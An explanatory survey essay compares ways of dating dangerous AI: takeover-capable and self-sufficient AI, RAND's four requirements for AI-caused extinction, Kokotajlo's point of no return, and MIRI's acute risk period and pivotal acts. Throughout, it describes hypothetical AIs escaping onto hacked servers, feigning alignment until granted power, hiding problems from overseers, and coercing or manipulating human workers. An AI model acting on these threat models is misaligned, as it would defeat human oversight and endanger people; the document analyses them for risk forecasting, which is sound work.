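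Restricting AI to a few copies would bring a different danger. An AI that escaped into enough rented or hacked servers could multiply with little competition. The researcher Carl Shulman compares this situation to "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks".

Karnofsky's argument is weakest on cooperation. To the objection that many companies and governments would have AIs, which would keep each other in check, he replies that the total strength of AIs against that of humans is what matters. This follows only if the AIs side with each other. If AIs working for rival governments had different goals, 300 million copies would not act as one force. Karnofsky assumes cooperation to explore what would happen if it occurred. His milestone therefore marks when AIs could defeat humanity by working together, and the chance that they would work together needs a separate estimate.

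### Takeover-capable AI

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, uses the term "takeover-capable AI". He reached his current definition in an online exchange with a critic of an earlier one. Under the earlier definition, an AI qualified if it would have more than a 25% chance of taking over if it tried, assuming nobody else had powerful AI. Indirect routes also counted, such as escaping and building a stronger AI that took over, or helping its developers or a rival of the United States seize power.

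The critic objected that existing AI systems might already meet the definition. If only one company or country were allowed to have powerful AI, it would gain a huge advantage as it built better models, even if its present ones were limited. Whether a system qualified would therefore depend mostly on the assumption that no one else could have powerful AI. A definition that included today's systems would fit poorly with the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which found that they cannot cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). They would first have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding what they do and resisting shutdown, among other things.

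The critic suggested replacing the milestone with two dates, one for when the theft of an AI model would be catastrophic and one for when an uncontrolled, power-seeking model would be. The test for the first date compares two futures. In one, the leading developers immediately make all their future models secure. In the other, thieves take the current models before the developers reach the same level of security. Theft is catastrophic if takeover is significantly more likely in the second future, perhaps twice as likely. The test for the other date compares a future in which developers immediately become good at judging which models are too dangerous to deploy with one in which they learn this six months later. Both tests isolate the harm that present models could do, because future precautions end up the same in both futures. Greenblatt agreed that his notion was problematic, but found the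 replacements even harder to think about.

He then offered a new definition. AI is takeover-capable once plausible interventions on known, human-controlled institutions within a few months would no longer be enough to prevent a plausible takeover. It can qualify in either of two ways:

- The AI could take over by itself. Here Greenblatt adopts the critic's suggestion that it may have human help, and may trick its helpers, but must end up holding the power. An AI running secretly on OpenAI's computers would not qualify if outsiders could defeat it by forcing the company to improve its security.
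- A group of people could take over almost immediately with the AI's help, and could then resist any intervention.

An AI that never disobeyed anyone could qualify in the second way. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes how a small group with exclusive access to advanced AI might use it to seize power, for example by hacking into a country's military robots. The group might need only a fraction of the armed forces, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that could keep the rest from intervening. Carlsmith's argument doesn't cover this danger because it concerns AI systems that seek power in ways nobody intended.

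The critic also asked what plausible intervention could keep China's chance of taking over below 25% if no other country could build powerful AI, since China could develop its own supply chains and put its data centres underground. Greenblatt answered that he counted a delay as prevention. He was trying to identify when even aggressive intervention by several parties might come too late. He thinks alerting the world to the danger would be much less useful after that point.

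This milestone depends on human institutions as well as on AI. The same model might be takeover-capable in a country whose government needs a year to act, but not in one whose government could inspect a data centre the next day. Forecasting the date therefore means forecasting politics too, so two people who agree about the technology may give different dates. The definition also uses the word "plausible" twice, and the 25% figure quantifies only one of those uses.

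### Self-sufficient AI

Cotra looked for a milestone that would cause fewer arguments of this kind. In her January 2026 post for Planned Obsolescence, she considers forecasting when AI systems working together could take over the world. She finds this more direct but much more confusing, partly because it is unclear what counts as a takeover. She prefers to ask whether AIs could keep multiplying if every human died, since this is easier to picture and still closely tied to the risk of extinction. She forecasts that AI might reach this point within five years and more likely than not will within ten. She thinks that if a plague killed everyone in early 2036, the AIs could probably keep living and growing for centuries.

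To survive, the AIs would have to repair and eventually replace the power stations, chips and buildings they run on, presumably with large numbers of robots. They would also have to multiply. At first they might make their software more efficient to fit more copies onto existing chips, but eventually they would need more hardware. That would mean mining high-purity quartz, turning it into silicon wafers, etching chips and building new power plants. Later they would need new science to get around shortages and to cope with the heat and pollution from their own industry. Cotra uses "indefinitely" to mean until they reach hard physical limits.

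Vitalik Buterin has proposed a similar definition of AGI, but Cotra's depends on deployment as well as ability. She considers this an advantage because forecasts of self-sufficiency reveal disagreements about how long deployment will take. She expects AI companies and chip manufacturers to race to automate their own work as soon as AI can do it, and doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years. Someone who expects a 20-year delay has a real disagreement with her about the future.

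The drawback is that the date alone does not show where people disagree. A forecaster who says 2070 might doubt that AI will become intelligent enough, or might only doubt that anyone will build the robots.

Cotra warns against waiting for this milestone before taking precautions, because AIs might take control while they still need human workers. They might then manipulate or coerce people into building whatever they lack, perhaps in secret. She finds the concept useful for near-term risk because a model that tried to take over this year would have to take steps towards self-sufficiency that people could watch for.

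### Cotra and Lee on when AI will stop needing people

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate in Asterisk magazine, Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, repeats her forecast that self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years and could come sooner. Her opponent, Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he sees a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

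Lee's doubts come largely from reporting on robots. He once visited Starship, whose small delivery robots seemed to work well, and wrote that they would soon be everywhere. Six years later the company had grown a lot, but its robots were not everywhere, even though he thinks they needed no major technological breakthrough. Waymo's self-driving cars basically work, but he expects the company to need years more to replace most taxi drivers. Once a humanoid robot is as capable as a person, he thinks it would take another 10 to 20 years to produce the 100 million or billion cheap, reliable ones that could take over people's work.

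Cotra and Lee both accept that factories already make thousands of humanoid robots and that these are not very useful. Cotra thinks this is mainly because their brains are poor. Lee mostly doubts the bodies, since he had said he would not be surprised if AI were intelligent enough for self-sufficiency within ten years. He points out that a human hand has many touch sensors and can pick something up without crushing it, which is much harder for a robot than dancing. The moderator, Clara Collier, cited the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argues that engineers don't yet have the sensors to collect the data such skills would require. Others reply that robots could use different senses, as self-driving cars use radar to make up for what their cameras lack.

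Lee turned out to care more about repair than about hands. He conceded that cheap, reliable robots with clumsy hands could do most tasks if people redesigned the world's machines, perhaps with bigger knobs. But he argued that a robot that goes back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor is not worth buying, whereas a human body can work for decades and heal its own cuts. He compared robots and humans to aeroplanes and birds. Aircraft outdo birds in some respects, but engineers are far from building one that can land on a branch and use as little energy as a bird.

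Cotra asked whether it would be right to extrapolate if everyone agreed that the robots were good enough and production was doubling every year. Lee agreed that falling manufacturing costs follow a fairly predictable curve, but said that repairability does not. Even if no robots broke down, factories that made 10,000 this year and doubled production annually would have made about 10 million after ten years, well short of Lee's 100 million. Tripling production annually would yield almost 300 million. Cotra's date therefore seems to require faster growth than a yearly doubling, a smaller robot workforce than Lee expects, or some other way for AI to get bodies.

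Cotra also describes a route that would not require an army of humanoid robots. AIs far more intelligent than people might direct laboratory work that produced tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. Lee thinks this might take decades of further development, but Cotra finds it hard to give it a very low probability. Slow progress in robotics would therefore lengthen her timeline without ruling out an early date.

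Robots might also lack knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks it might take the rest of humanity decades to restart the plants, because thousands of workers know details such as which settings stop a particular machine from failing. Cotra replies that companies might already have trained AI on this knowledge, because automating the work would be profitable. Or the AIs might be good enough at learning to read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

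The next dispute was over whether automating chip plants would be profitable. Lee questioned whether workers limit a plant's output, since if machines replaced them and the plant ran no faster, the owner would save only their wages. He suspected that most routine work there is already automated and that people remain mainly to fix things. Cotra replied that the profit would come from building more plants, because AI companies already want more chips than the manufacturer TSMC can make. Collier added that a shortage of trained workers is holding back new plants in the United States. Lee accepted that more plants would be profitable and said he didn't know the industry well enough to hold a strong view.

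As Collier pointed out, the incentive is probably weaker in the thousands of other industries that supply the plants, such as mining and transport. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to handle most of that work. She compares them to language models, which learned coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time because developers trained them on a broad range of material. Lee expects companies to keep using specialised machines that do 95 to 99% of a job, with a person to carry the parts and make repairs. If he is right, automation could be very extensive and still leave AI dependent on people.

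Cotra also asked about an easier milestone, in which an AI survives with the help of a thousand unskilled workers who wear cameras and earpieces and do what it tells them. Lee thinks an AI could in theory run a whole society this way a decade or more before robots could do everything people do, though he hopes the workers wouldn't put up with it. But he thinks the AI would need tens of millions of workers, because if a thousand were enough, it could use a thousand unreliable robots instead and keep replacing them.

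Cotra said she meant a few thousand people working alongside millions of robots. Lee still thought this was far too few, because many jobs have a small part that only a person can do, and those jobs are scattered around the world, so that a mine in Chile, for example, needs somebody in Chile.

Cotra guesses that keeping today's AIs running takes tens of millions of people, and Lee didn't dispute it. Cotra wants researchers to estimate the number carefully and track it as it falls. Once AI needs only a few thousand or a few hundred people, it might be able to rely on those who were willing to help or whom it could coerce.

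### What RAND thinks extinction would take

RAND published a report in 2025 on whether AI could cause human extinction. Its lead researcher, Michael Vermeer, summarised it in the *Scientific American* article "Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?" His team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They asked only whether an AI could cause extinction, not whether it would try. They did not count disasters that left a few thousand survivors, since that many could eventually rebuild the species.

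Nuclear weapons would probably not kill everyone. Even if an AI fired all of the more than 12,000 warheads, they could not irradiate all farmland or throw up as much ash as the meteor that killed the dinosaurs. A single disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave over 800,000 alive. A combination of engineered diseases could probably kill nearly everyone it reached, though the AI would then have to deal with communities that had isolated themselves. Ordinary global warming would leave people somewhere to live, perhaps near the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and the team concluded that a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the mass of plastic people produce each year, would make the whole planet uninhabitable.

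The team identified four things an AI would need, and concluded that it would fail without all of them:

1. It would have to adopt extinction as an objective.
2. It would need control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants.
3. It would have to persuade people to help it, and hide what it was doing for long enough.
4. It would have to be able to carry on without people, because finishing the job would take further action after society began to collapse.

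The fourth requirement is close to Cotra's self-sufficiency, though an AI whose only goal was to finish killing people could manage with less, since it wouldn't need to keep multiplying for centuries. The first requirement is a motive rather than an ability. Critch and Krueger would dispute it, because in their account people could die out as a side effect of something else an AI was doing, in the way the virus kills its host. Vermeer says that none of his team's scenarios could happen by accident, but those scenarios all describe an AI that sets out to kill everyone. The finding about industrial gases gives Critch and Krueger some support, because it suggests that an industry smaller than plastics could make the Earth uninhabitable. But an AI running such an industry would be prepotent only if people could not stop it even if they all agreed to.

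*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply from the campaign group Existential Risk Observatory, argues that extinction becomes easy once AI has control. An AI in charge could order one part of the population to kill another, as governments have done in past genocides, and it would have no need to hurry. Secrecy, RAND's third requirement, would then matter much less, and the AI could develop the ability to survive without people after the takeover. The reply does not show that AI can get control, but it does give a reason to date the danger from the loss of control, because by the time an AI met all four of RAND's requirements, it might be many years too late to resist.

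### An AI that rules but still needs workers

The definitions give different results for an AI that could seize control of the world's governments and armies but would collapse if people stopped working for it.

| Milestone | What people are supposed to do to resist | Does this AI count? |
|---|---|---|
| Prepotent AI | Agree unanimously to stop it | Probably not, unless they are unable to strike |
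| AI able to defeat humanity | Fight with the combined forces of the world | Yes |
| Takeover-capable AI | Whatever is plausible within a few months | Yes, if they could not stop it in that time |
| Self-sufficient AI | Nothing, because everyone is dead | No |
| AI able to cause extinction (RAND) | Isolate themselves and adapt | No |

Karnofsky includes enslavement in his definition of defeat. Greenblatt has also said that after a takeover an AI might keep industry going with robots, loyal humans or people it had enslaved.

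Prepotence is harder to judge. If every worker agreed to stop the AI, they could strike and it would fail. It could threaten them, but it could not kill them all and survive. On a literal reading, then, it is not prepotent unless it had already changed the Earth beyond repair or had enough supplies to outlast a strike. But an AI that controlled food and communications might make a general strike impossible to organise, even if everybody wanted one. Critch and Krueger suppose that people agree, but do not explain whether they can also find out that they agree and act together.

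The choice of definition can change the forecast date by a decade or more. Lee's median forecast for AI self-sufficiency is 50 years away, but he thinks an AI could in theory run a society of human workers at least ten years before robots could replace them. A government that planned for the later date might not be ready for the earlier one. Self-sufficiency is a reasonable marker for someone worried about extinction, but someone worried about humanity losing all say over the future would need an earlier one.

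An AI that needs human workers has a reason to keep them alive, and this gives them some power over it. How much power depends on how many workers it needs, which is the number Cotra wants to track. Tens of millions of workers spread across the world's mines, ports and power stations would be hard to guard, and some would surely refuse to work. A few thousand would be much easier to watch or bribe. But even an AI that depended on 50 million workers would have no practical need for the other eight billion people.

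## The view that what matters is the point of no return

In 2020 Kokotajlo proposed a milestone that, unlike prepotence, takeover capability and self-sufficiency, isn't defined by what AI could do. His point of no return is the day when people trying to reduce the risk from AI lose the ability to reduce it significantly. It could come years before any AI controls a government, and perhaps while AI is still too weak to control one. Kokotajlo later worked at OpenAI and now runs the AI Futures Project.

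The career question that prompted his post shows why the gap between the point of no return and a takeover matters. Suppose a student expects an AI takeover in 2040 and would finish her training in 2035. She might think she would have five useful years, but she would have none if the point of no return came in 2033.

Kokotajlo credits Toby Ord with essentially the same idea. Ord advises people to focus on the time when they can still do something about a catastrophe rather than the time when it happens. His example is climate change, where the effects are so delayed that humanity might lose its chance to prevent a disaster long before the disaster happens.

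In a later edit to the post, Kokotajlo distinguished points of no return that AI causes from those with other causes. AI forecasts should cover only the first kind, but a student deciding on graduate school should also allow for nuclear war and pandemics.

### How it could be too late before a takeover

In Kokotajlo's first example, a company has built a superhuman AI agent and keeps it "in its box", unable to act on the outside world. Nobody knows how to align it. Other developers will soon have their own versions, and there is too little time to convince them of the danger. They will release an unaligned AI, and only another unaligned AI could oppose it. An AI conquest might take years, but Kokotajlo considers it already too late to prevent.

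In this story, the first company's precautions may all be working. It is too late because its rivals are close behind and barely listen. If they were ten years behind, the same AI in the same box would not mark a point of no return.

The second example involves only weak, narrow AIs that have spread through the economy. They are beginning to speed up progress, and AI's abilities are improving much faster than the methods for making it safe. So much money depends on them that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow development or keep AIs out of positions of power. People wish they had done more safety research earlier, or built a political movement while the opposition was weaker. The obstacle is the people who profit from AI, so no system needs to be generally able or to have a plan of its own. A more capable AI might do the damage later, but by then it would be too late to prevent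 it.

In the third example, AI is good at persuasion and not much else. Ideological factions with the most money and data use it to spread their ideas, and public debate becomes so tribal that neither governments nor AI developers will take AI risk seriously. Alternatively, the people working on AI risk might themselves fall out or get worse at finding the truth. In *Persuasion Tools*, Kokotajlo (2020) calls this an AI takeover "without AGI or agency", though he didn't expect the extreme version. He thought persuasion tools would improve gradually and defences would improve too, so public reasoning would deteriorate, but not massively.

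He was still worried about persuasion in August 2026, when he told the legal publication Lawfare that if 100 million Americans used a chatbot with a hidden agenda, even subtle propaganda for its owners' preferred candidate could have a large effect. His interviewer, Kevin Frazier, mentioned research by Jillian Fisher of the University of Washington, who found that a subtly biased chatbot could begin to change its users' views. Her finding is some evidence that chatbots can persuade people in this way, but it is far from showing that a society could lose its ability to reason about AI.

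### Why not watch economic growth?

An obvious alternative is to watch the world economy. In 2020 Cotra thought of transformative AI as software that would make the economy grow ten times as fast if people used it wherever it was profitable. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano also proposed using growth to measure the speed of AI's rise. In his version of a slow rise, world output doubles within four years before it first doubles within one. Output growing at 3% a year takes more than 23 years to double, while doubling in four years requires about 19% a year, so the change would be hard to miss. Some people also found the lack of such growth reassuring, arguing that transformative AI had to be at least five years away because otherwise AI would already be adding to growth.

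Kokotajlo, in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, replies that faster growth will come some time after AI acquires the abilities that produce it, since he doubts that anything else, such as fusion power or space mining, will accelerate the whole economy within about 20 years. A point of no return caused by AI will also follow certain abilities, but they may be different ones. The two dates will match only if both sets of abilities arrive together and take about equally long to have their effects. He thinks anyone who expects this needs to explain why.

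So far this shows only that the dates could differ. Kokotajlo then gives several reasons why the point of no return might come first.

Cost is one reason the point of no return could come before AI automates much of the world's work. New abilities tend to appear first in very expensive AIs. Automating much of the world's work requires AI that is cheaper than the workers, but a political faction might follow the advice of a single AI that costs a million dollars a day to run. Kokotajlo imagines a government that takes over the country's main computing centres and builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. At that price it could replace hardly anyone, yet it might be clever enough to outmanoeuvre the government's opponents.

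Political and military victories can also be quicker than accelerating the economy, which requires companies to design new products and robots, test them, build factories and displace established competitors. Cortés, for example, conquered Mexico in two years.

The AI might also need to do much less than either of these. Kokotajlo argues that an unaligned AI wins once it has neutralised its opposition, because time is then on its side. In 2020 that opposition was "a tiny group of researchers and weirdos" who wrote blog posts. If their safety method had failed, the AI would only have to persuade the authorities that the method had worked and that the critics were paranoid. Many respected people would probably be saying so already. Competition between AIs might not help humans, since the European empires conquered other peoples while fighting each other.

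Kokotajlo also describes routes to the point of no return that don't depend on a scheming AI. Superpowers in a cold war might hoard their best AI, keeping it out of the wider economy. Causing a catastrophe might also be easier than making the world rich. He thought dozens of actors could already cause an existential catastrophe in 2020, while none could accelerate world growth.

Kokotajlo's historical precedent is European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world output was still on roughly the path it had followed since antiquity. Growth picked up only around 1850. Kokotajlo thinks that by 1700 non-Western peoples could do little to change who would dominate the world. He warns against relying heavily on the comparison, and one chosen case cannot show how often conquest comes before growth. But the case does show that power can shift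 decisively before growth accelerates.

One objection is that AI has many more ways to be useful than to end people's influence over the future, so some extra economic growth should come first. Kokotajlo replies that a noticeable acceleration might require automating something like 30% of human tasks, and that by then AI might be able to do enough of them to cause at least one point of no return. Both the objection and the reply are guesses about the order in which abilities will arrive. He accepted that the market value of leading AI companies would be a much better indicator than world output.

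More recent thinking about the delay between inventing AI and using it gives his argument some support. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* (2026), Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, estimates the gap between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them. He gives a 25% chance that it will be shorter than three years and a 50% chance that it will be shorter than ten. In a gap of several years, AI could become very dangerous while the growth figures still looked fairly ordinary.

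Kokotajlo wrote that the point of no return need not come before faster growth, since the two might coincide or growth might come years earlier. He called growth a poor proxy because of this uncertainty. Critics can fairly answer that a point of no return is much harder to measure than growth. He prefers an imprecise definition of what people care about to a precise definition of something else, which is reasonable for someone choosing a career but less helpful to a forecaster who has to settle a bet.

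### Unable to stop AI, or unwilling to

In 2025 another writer distinguished a hard point of no return from a soft one. The hard point comes when AI systems are powerful and intelligent enough to prevent humanity from turning them off. The soft point comes when people could still turn the systems off but will not want to, because their economies, armies or even romantic relationships depend on them. The writer expected the soft point to come first and thought it roughly as irreversible as the hard one.

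The hard point is close to the milestones based on AI's capacity to defeat or disempower people. Critch and Krueger's definition of prepotent AI deliberately excludes the soft point, since they ask what people could do if everyone agreed. Kokotajlo's second example, in which commercial interests block every attempt to slow down, is a soft point of no return.

One reader thought the world had clearly passed the soft point already. Another recalled that OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o when it released GPT-5, then brought it back for paying users because the public liked it. But that shows only that a company gave in to its customers. This second reader would place the real point of no return later, when even the people in charge can no longer discover that an AI is misaligned, or can no longer act on the discovery.

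A third reader objected that governments with no wish to restrict AI today may strongly want to in a few years, so it is odd to call a lack of political will a point of no return. He suggested that China's leader might decide to stop superintelligence and threaten war to get an international agreement, or that voters who had lost their jobs to AI might elect a government hostile to it. He admitted that waiting four years for an election could take too long. The writer answered that the soft point of no return means AI interests have captured institutions so thoroughly that no independent will to govern is left, which is more than a lack of interest in regulation.

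That answer makes the definition consistent, but it also makes the soft point much harder to identify, because a government that refuses to act may be captured or merely uninterested. People have passed a point of no return only if political will does not recover before the hard point, when AI becomes able to resist. Whether a period of political paralysis is final therefore depends partly on how soon AI gains that ability, and people living through the period may not know if it is final.

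### Is there a point at all?

A critic in the comments on Kokotajlo's post agreed that an outcome has to be prevented before it happens, but objected to treating the point of no return as a fact about the world that is independent of people's plans. His example was a 1 kg ball falling towards the ground. When it becomes too late to stop the ball depends on the net. A falling ball gains momentum at a steady rate, so a net that can withstand twice as much momentum can catch the ball after twice as long a fall. It would therefore be strange to work out the point of no return first and then use it to decide how strong a net to buy.

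Kokotajlo agreed, saying he had always meant the point to be relative to a "we", some group whose influence could shrink drastically. So a minister and a graduate student may have different points of no return, and so may two students if one has better ideas. Another commenter noted that the definition also needs some limit on what counts as possible. Otherwise it would never be too late, since in principle somebody could always type out the code for a friendly AI.

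The critic still doubted that people's influence over the future would ever collapse at an identifiable moment. He argued that someone as pessimistic as Kokotajlo should think people had already lost most of it. They would have lost some when OpenAI launched, some when the mathematician Norbert Wiener did not drop everything in 1960 to work on alignment, and some when the ancient Greeks failed to discover natural selection. Unlike an AI takeover, which would be a physical event with a definite date, the point of no return would summarize many judgements about what people might have done.

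Kokotajlo had conceded part of this in the original post, where he wrote that people might lose influence gradually over several years, and that the loss might have begun years ago. The critic thought he had treated this as an afterthought when it was what was actually happening. Kokotajlo replied that past losses don't count, because he measures the loss from the influence people have now. The point of no return is when most of the little influence they have left is gone.

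To see how much the concession matters, suppose people's influence over AI risk falls by a fifth every year. Half of it is gone after about three years and nine-tenths after about ten, so the date moves by about seven years depending on whether "mostly" means half or nine-tenths. Measuring from the present creates another problem. A forecaster who measures again a year later will find that nine-tenths of the remaining influence will be gone in another ten years, so her point of no return is always ten years away even though she keeps losing influence. She can avoid this by fixing a starting year, but Kokotajlo's definition does not require this.

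The career advice holds up better than the idea of a single date. Compare a student who starts work now and continues for ten years with one who trains for five years and then works for five. If both had full influence until a sudden cut-off after ten years, training would have to make the second student twice as effective per year to be worth it. If influence fell by a fifth every year, training would have to make her about four times as effective. A gradual decline therefore gives her a stronger reason to start early, even though it has no final date.

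A sudden loss is still possible in some cases, such as Kokotajlo's first example, which might depend on a single decision by a rival to release its AI. The critic's objection fits the second and third examples much better, since commercial interests and bad public debate both build up slowly. Some writers go further and argue that people could lose control through many such small changes, without crossing any threshold.

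### Keeping a way back

Kokotajlo's later work with the AI Futures Project uses the idea more than the phrase. In *AI 2027*, published in 2025, AGI arrives in 2027 and AI takes over by 2030, according to 80,000 Hours. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that in the scenario's worse ending, the AIs pretend to be aligned until people have given them so much hard power that they no longer need to pretend. One reader placed the point of no return at the moment when the company clears its AI, Agent-4, of suspicion, before anyone in the story would see a takeover.

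The AI Futures Project's next scenario, *AI 2040* (2026), also called "Plan A", recommends a way to avoid that outcome. In it, the United States and China act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who published an interview with Kokotajlo for the 80,000 Hours podcast, list four principles behind the plan: governments should buy time, make AI research completely transparent, spread AI widely and keep progress reversible.

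The last principle is the closest to his 2020 argument. A delay could backfire because the world would keep building computers. If the deal collapsed after some years, the race to superintelligence would restart with perhaps 10 or 100 times as much computing power. Kokotajlo told Lawfare he estimated that 100 times as much would make research roughly ten times as fast. A step that took a year before the deal would then take about five weeks, leaving much less time to notice a problem and respond.

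Plan A therefore includes a way to destroy every data centre built under the deal. The United States and China would both have access to kill switches. In case someone had sabotaged the switches, the United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, so that each side could easily seize the other's. Faced with a seizure, the owners would presumably wreck the machines rather than hand them over, which would leave each country with roughly the computers it had at the start.

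Destroying computers would not undo everything, however, because Plan A requires companies to publish how they train their models. Rivals would keep that knowledge, so a race that restarted on the old machines would still use the new methods. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox published, Kokotajlo himself says that perhaps not all of the progress would be reversible.

The plan also shows why fast growth need not mean it is too late. By 2032 or 2033 in the scenario, the economy is growing by about 85% a year, but governments can still pause AI development and even return to the old stock of computers. Kokotajlo and his colleagues give Plan A, or something like it, only a 5 to 20% chance of happening. Even if it does, he sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe, partly because a misaligned AI that understood its situation could hide the problem until it was too late.

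Growth may also weaken the plan's safeguard. In the plan, only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036 or 2037, and a dividend from the AI economy supports people who have lost theirs. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that if one country destroyed the other's data centres in peacetime, the other would retaliate and the whole economy would crash. He sees the switches as a last resort, for a time when each side fears that the other will build superintelligence and attack. But the more people depend on the new data centres, the more frightened a government would have to be to destroy them, and by 2037 perhaps no government would be willing to use the switches, even if they still worked.

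## The view that what matters is a period: the acute risk period and crunch time

The point of no return is the moment when people's chance to reduce the risk runs out. Other writers define the period when people still have that chance, and recommend how to use it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, writes about the acute risk period, when someone could at any time build AI that destroys or disempowers humanity and nothing reliably prevents it. Cotra uses "crunch time" for a shorter period, when AI greatly speeds up AI research but is not yet beyond human control.

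### Reasoning backwards from a good future

MIRI (2017) described the acute risk period in a fundraising appeal. MIRI imagined that the long-run future had gone well, asked what had most likely happened just before that, and asked the same of each answer until it reached something people could do in 2017.

Nobody can say with much confidence what the best future would be, so MIRI expected anyone who rushed to lock one in to make catastrophic mistakes. People would first need a stable period in which to improve their judgement and finish solving the alignment problem. That period cannot begin until the acute risk ends, because the threat of an AGI catastrophe within decades forces people to decide in a hurry.

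MIRI thought that ending the acute risk period would take some new technology, and that the most likely way to get one soon enough was to use AGI. This AGI would only have to carry out the fairly small set of science and engineering tasks needed to end the danger. MIRI called it a minimal aligned AGI. "Minimal" refers to its abilities, which MIRI thought developers should keep to the bare minimum because it expected every extra ability to make alignment harder. Some readers thought the term meant "minimally aligned", with as little safety work as developers could get away with. A later post, *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"*, corrected them. It also explained that the steps described what MIRI would be least surprised to see if everything turned out well, not MIRI's own plan.

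MIRI thought the developers would need strict secrecy, leaders committed to the common good, and a big enough lead over their rivals to spend time on safety. They would also need to understand their system well enough to explain what each part of it was working on, much as security engineers can explain why a program has no unforeseen weaknesses. MIRI believed no existing project met all these conditions. It also expected that making most kinds of AGI safe afterwards would delay developers by several years.

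The appeal describes the end of the period in much more detail than its beginning. On a strict reading, the period begins only when somebody has the means to build such an AI. But MIRI's argument for urgency rests on the chance of a catastrophe "over the next few decades", which suggests a broader reading on which the period had already begun in 2017.

The end of the period is clearer in principle. It comes when something reliably stops everyone from building an AI that could destroy or disempower humanity. That depends as much on how well people are protected as on how advanced AI is, so the period could end while AI was still becoming more powerful.

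### Pivotal acts

People around MIRI often call the step that would end the danger a pivotal act. Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, defined the term in 2015 as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. He asked people not to stretch the term, since supporters of a research project will be tempted to call the project pivotal because it might help somehow.

*"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* (2022) discusses one of his examples, an AI that copies human researchers into computers. The copies could do decades or centuries of unhurried work on alignment, and they would not exist without the AI. By contrast, an AI that could prove mathematical theorems would advance mathematics, which might help alignment, but it would be one contribution among many. The post objects that people had begun to use "pivotal act" for anything that delays AGI by a few years. In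 the comments, a defender of the term allows that a delay could qualify if a second plan makes use of it. For example, a six-year delay would be enough if somebody had a plan that would succeed as long as humanity survived the first six years after AGI.

Another commenter thought people should drop the term. He compared AI safety with nuclear plant safety, where engineers rely on many layers of protection and rarely on one heroic intervention. A SWAT team that stormed the control room could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster, but most of a plant's safety comes from other measures. The defender replied that such general rules don't show when a situation is an exception to them. He argued that if AGI destroys the world by default, people need to name the events that would prevent it, and that vague optimism about many small improvements lets them avoid doing so. The post's author partly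 agreed with both. He wasn't sure that a single act was necessary, but he thought many plans that sound helpful would not end the acute risk period even if people carried out all of them.

Yudkowsky's best-known example of a pivotal act is having an AGI burn all the world's GPUs, the chips on which AI runs. He argues that there is no "pivotal weak act", one that an AI too weak to be dangerous could perform, because any AI powerful enough to stop everyone else from building AGI is also powerful enough to be dangerous.

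### Critch's objection

Critch (2022), in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, agrees with Yudkowsky that no weak act would be enough, and concludes that no single institution should attempt a strong one. If a laboratory intends to burn everybody's chips, its rivals will fear that it may destroy the world by mistake, and will race to carry out a pivotal act first. The laboratory would also have to hire people willing to violate property rights and national borders. Its chief executive might then wonder whether one of them would leave with a copy of the AI and use it against the company for some greater good.

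Critch still thinks that humanity needs to change course, but through a pivotal process, in which many institutions each make part of the change. In his example, the internet becomes far more secure and gains an "AI immune system", a network of devices that use electromagnetic pulses to shut down any equipment that seems to be running rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one company imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if some firms designed the devices and various governments installed them in their own territories. He thinks the process would be safer because it would happen piece by piece, and more practical because it would cause less alarm, though he doesn't claim that it will succeed.

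Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the example sounds gentler only because it is vague. He asked who would run the global dictatorship that operated the devices, how it would monitor every computer, and what violence it would use against countries that refused. He had chosen the phrase "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such things are. Other readers objected that a false alarm might amount to firing a missile, perhaps into China or Russia, and that a program complicated enough to recognise rogue AI would probably be complicated enough for a rogue AI to hack.

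These replies seriously weaken the example, since spreading a coercive system among many governments does not make it less coercive. But they do not answer Critch's main objection, which is that a laboratory known to be planning a decisive act gives its rivals a reason to hurry, whatever the act is. An openly negotiated agreement need not have that effect, because the rivals can take part.

Some defenders of pivotal acts argue that the people who carry one out should use it only to remove the danger, then leave the larger decisions about the future to a fair process that allows for moral progress. This fits MIRI's insistence on a stable period, but everyone else would have to trust a small group to give up extraordinary power.

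### MIRI's turn to an international halt

MIRI itself moved away from the route through AGI. In 2020 it announced that the research programme it had begun in 2017, most of which was confidential, had largely failed. In 2023 it made policy and public communication its main work, partly because far more people, including policymakers, had begun to discuss extinction from AI after the release of ChatGPT. This made strong regulation look more achievable. MIRI now wants the major governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people.

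A halt would end the acute risk without anyone having to build an aligned AGI first. It is also closer to Critch's process than to Yudkowsky's chip-burning, since many governments would carry it out. But it would have to be reliable, and Yudkowsky's question about countries that refuse to let others inspect their computers applies to a treaty too. It would also have to last, because the acute risk period would resume if the halt collapsed before people had solved alignment or found some other protection.

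### How Cotra describes crunch time

In an 80,000 Hours podcast interview recorded in October 2025 and released in February 2026, Cotra said crunch time starts when AI has fully or almost fully automated research and development at the leading AI company, and perhaps at all AI companies. Progress that she would expect to take ten years or more with people doing most of the work might then take a year or two, or even six months.

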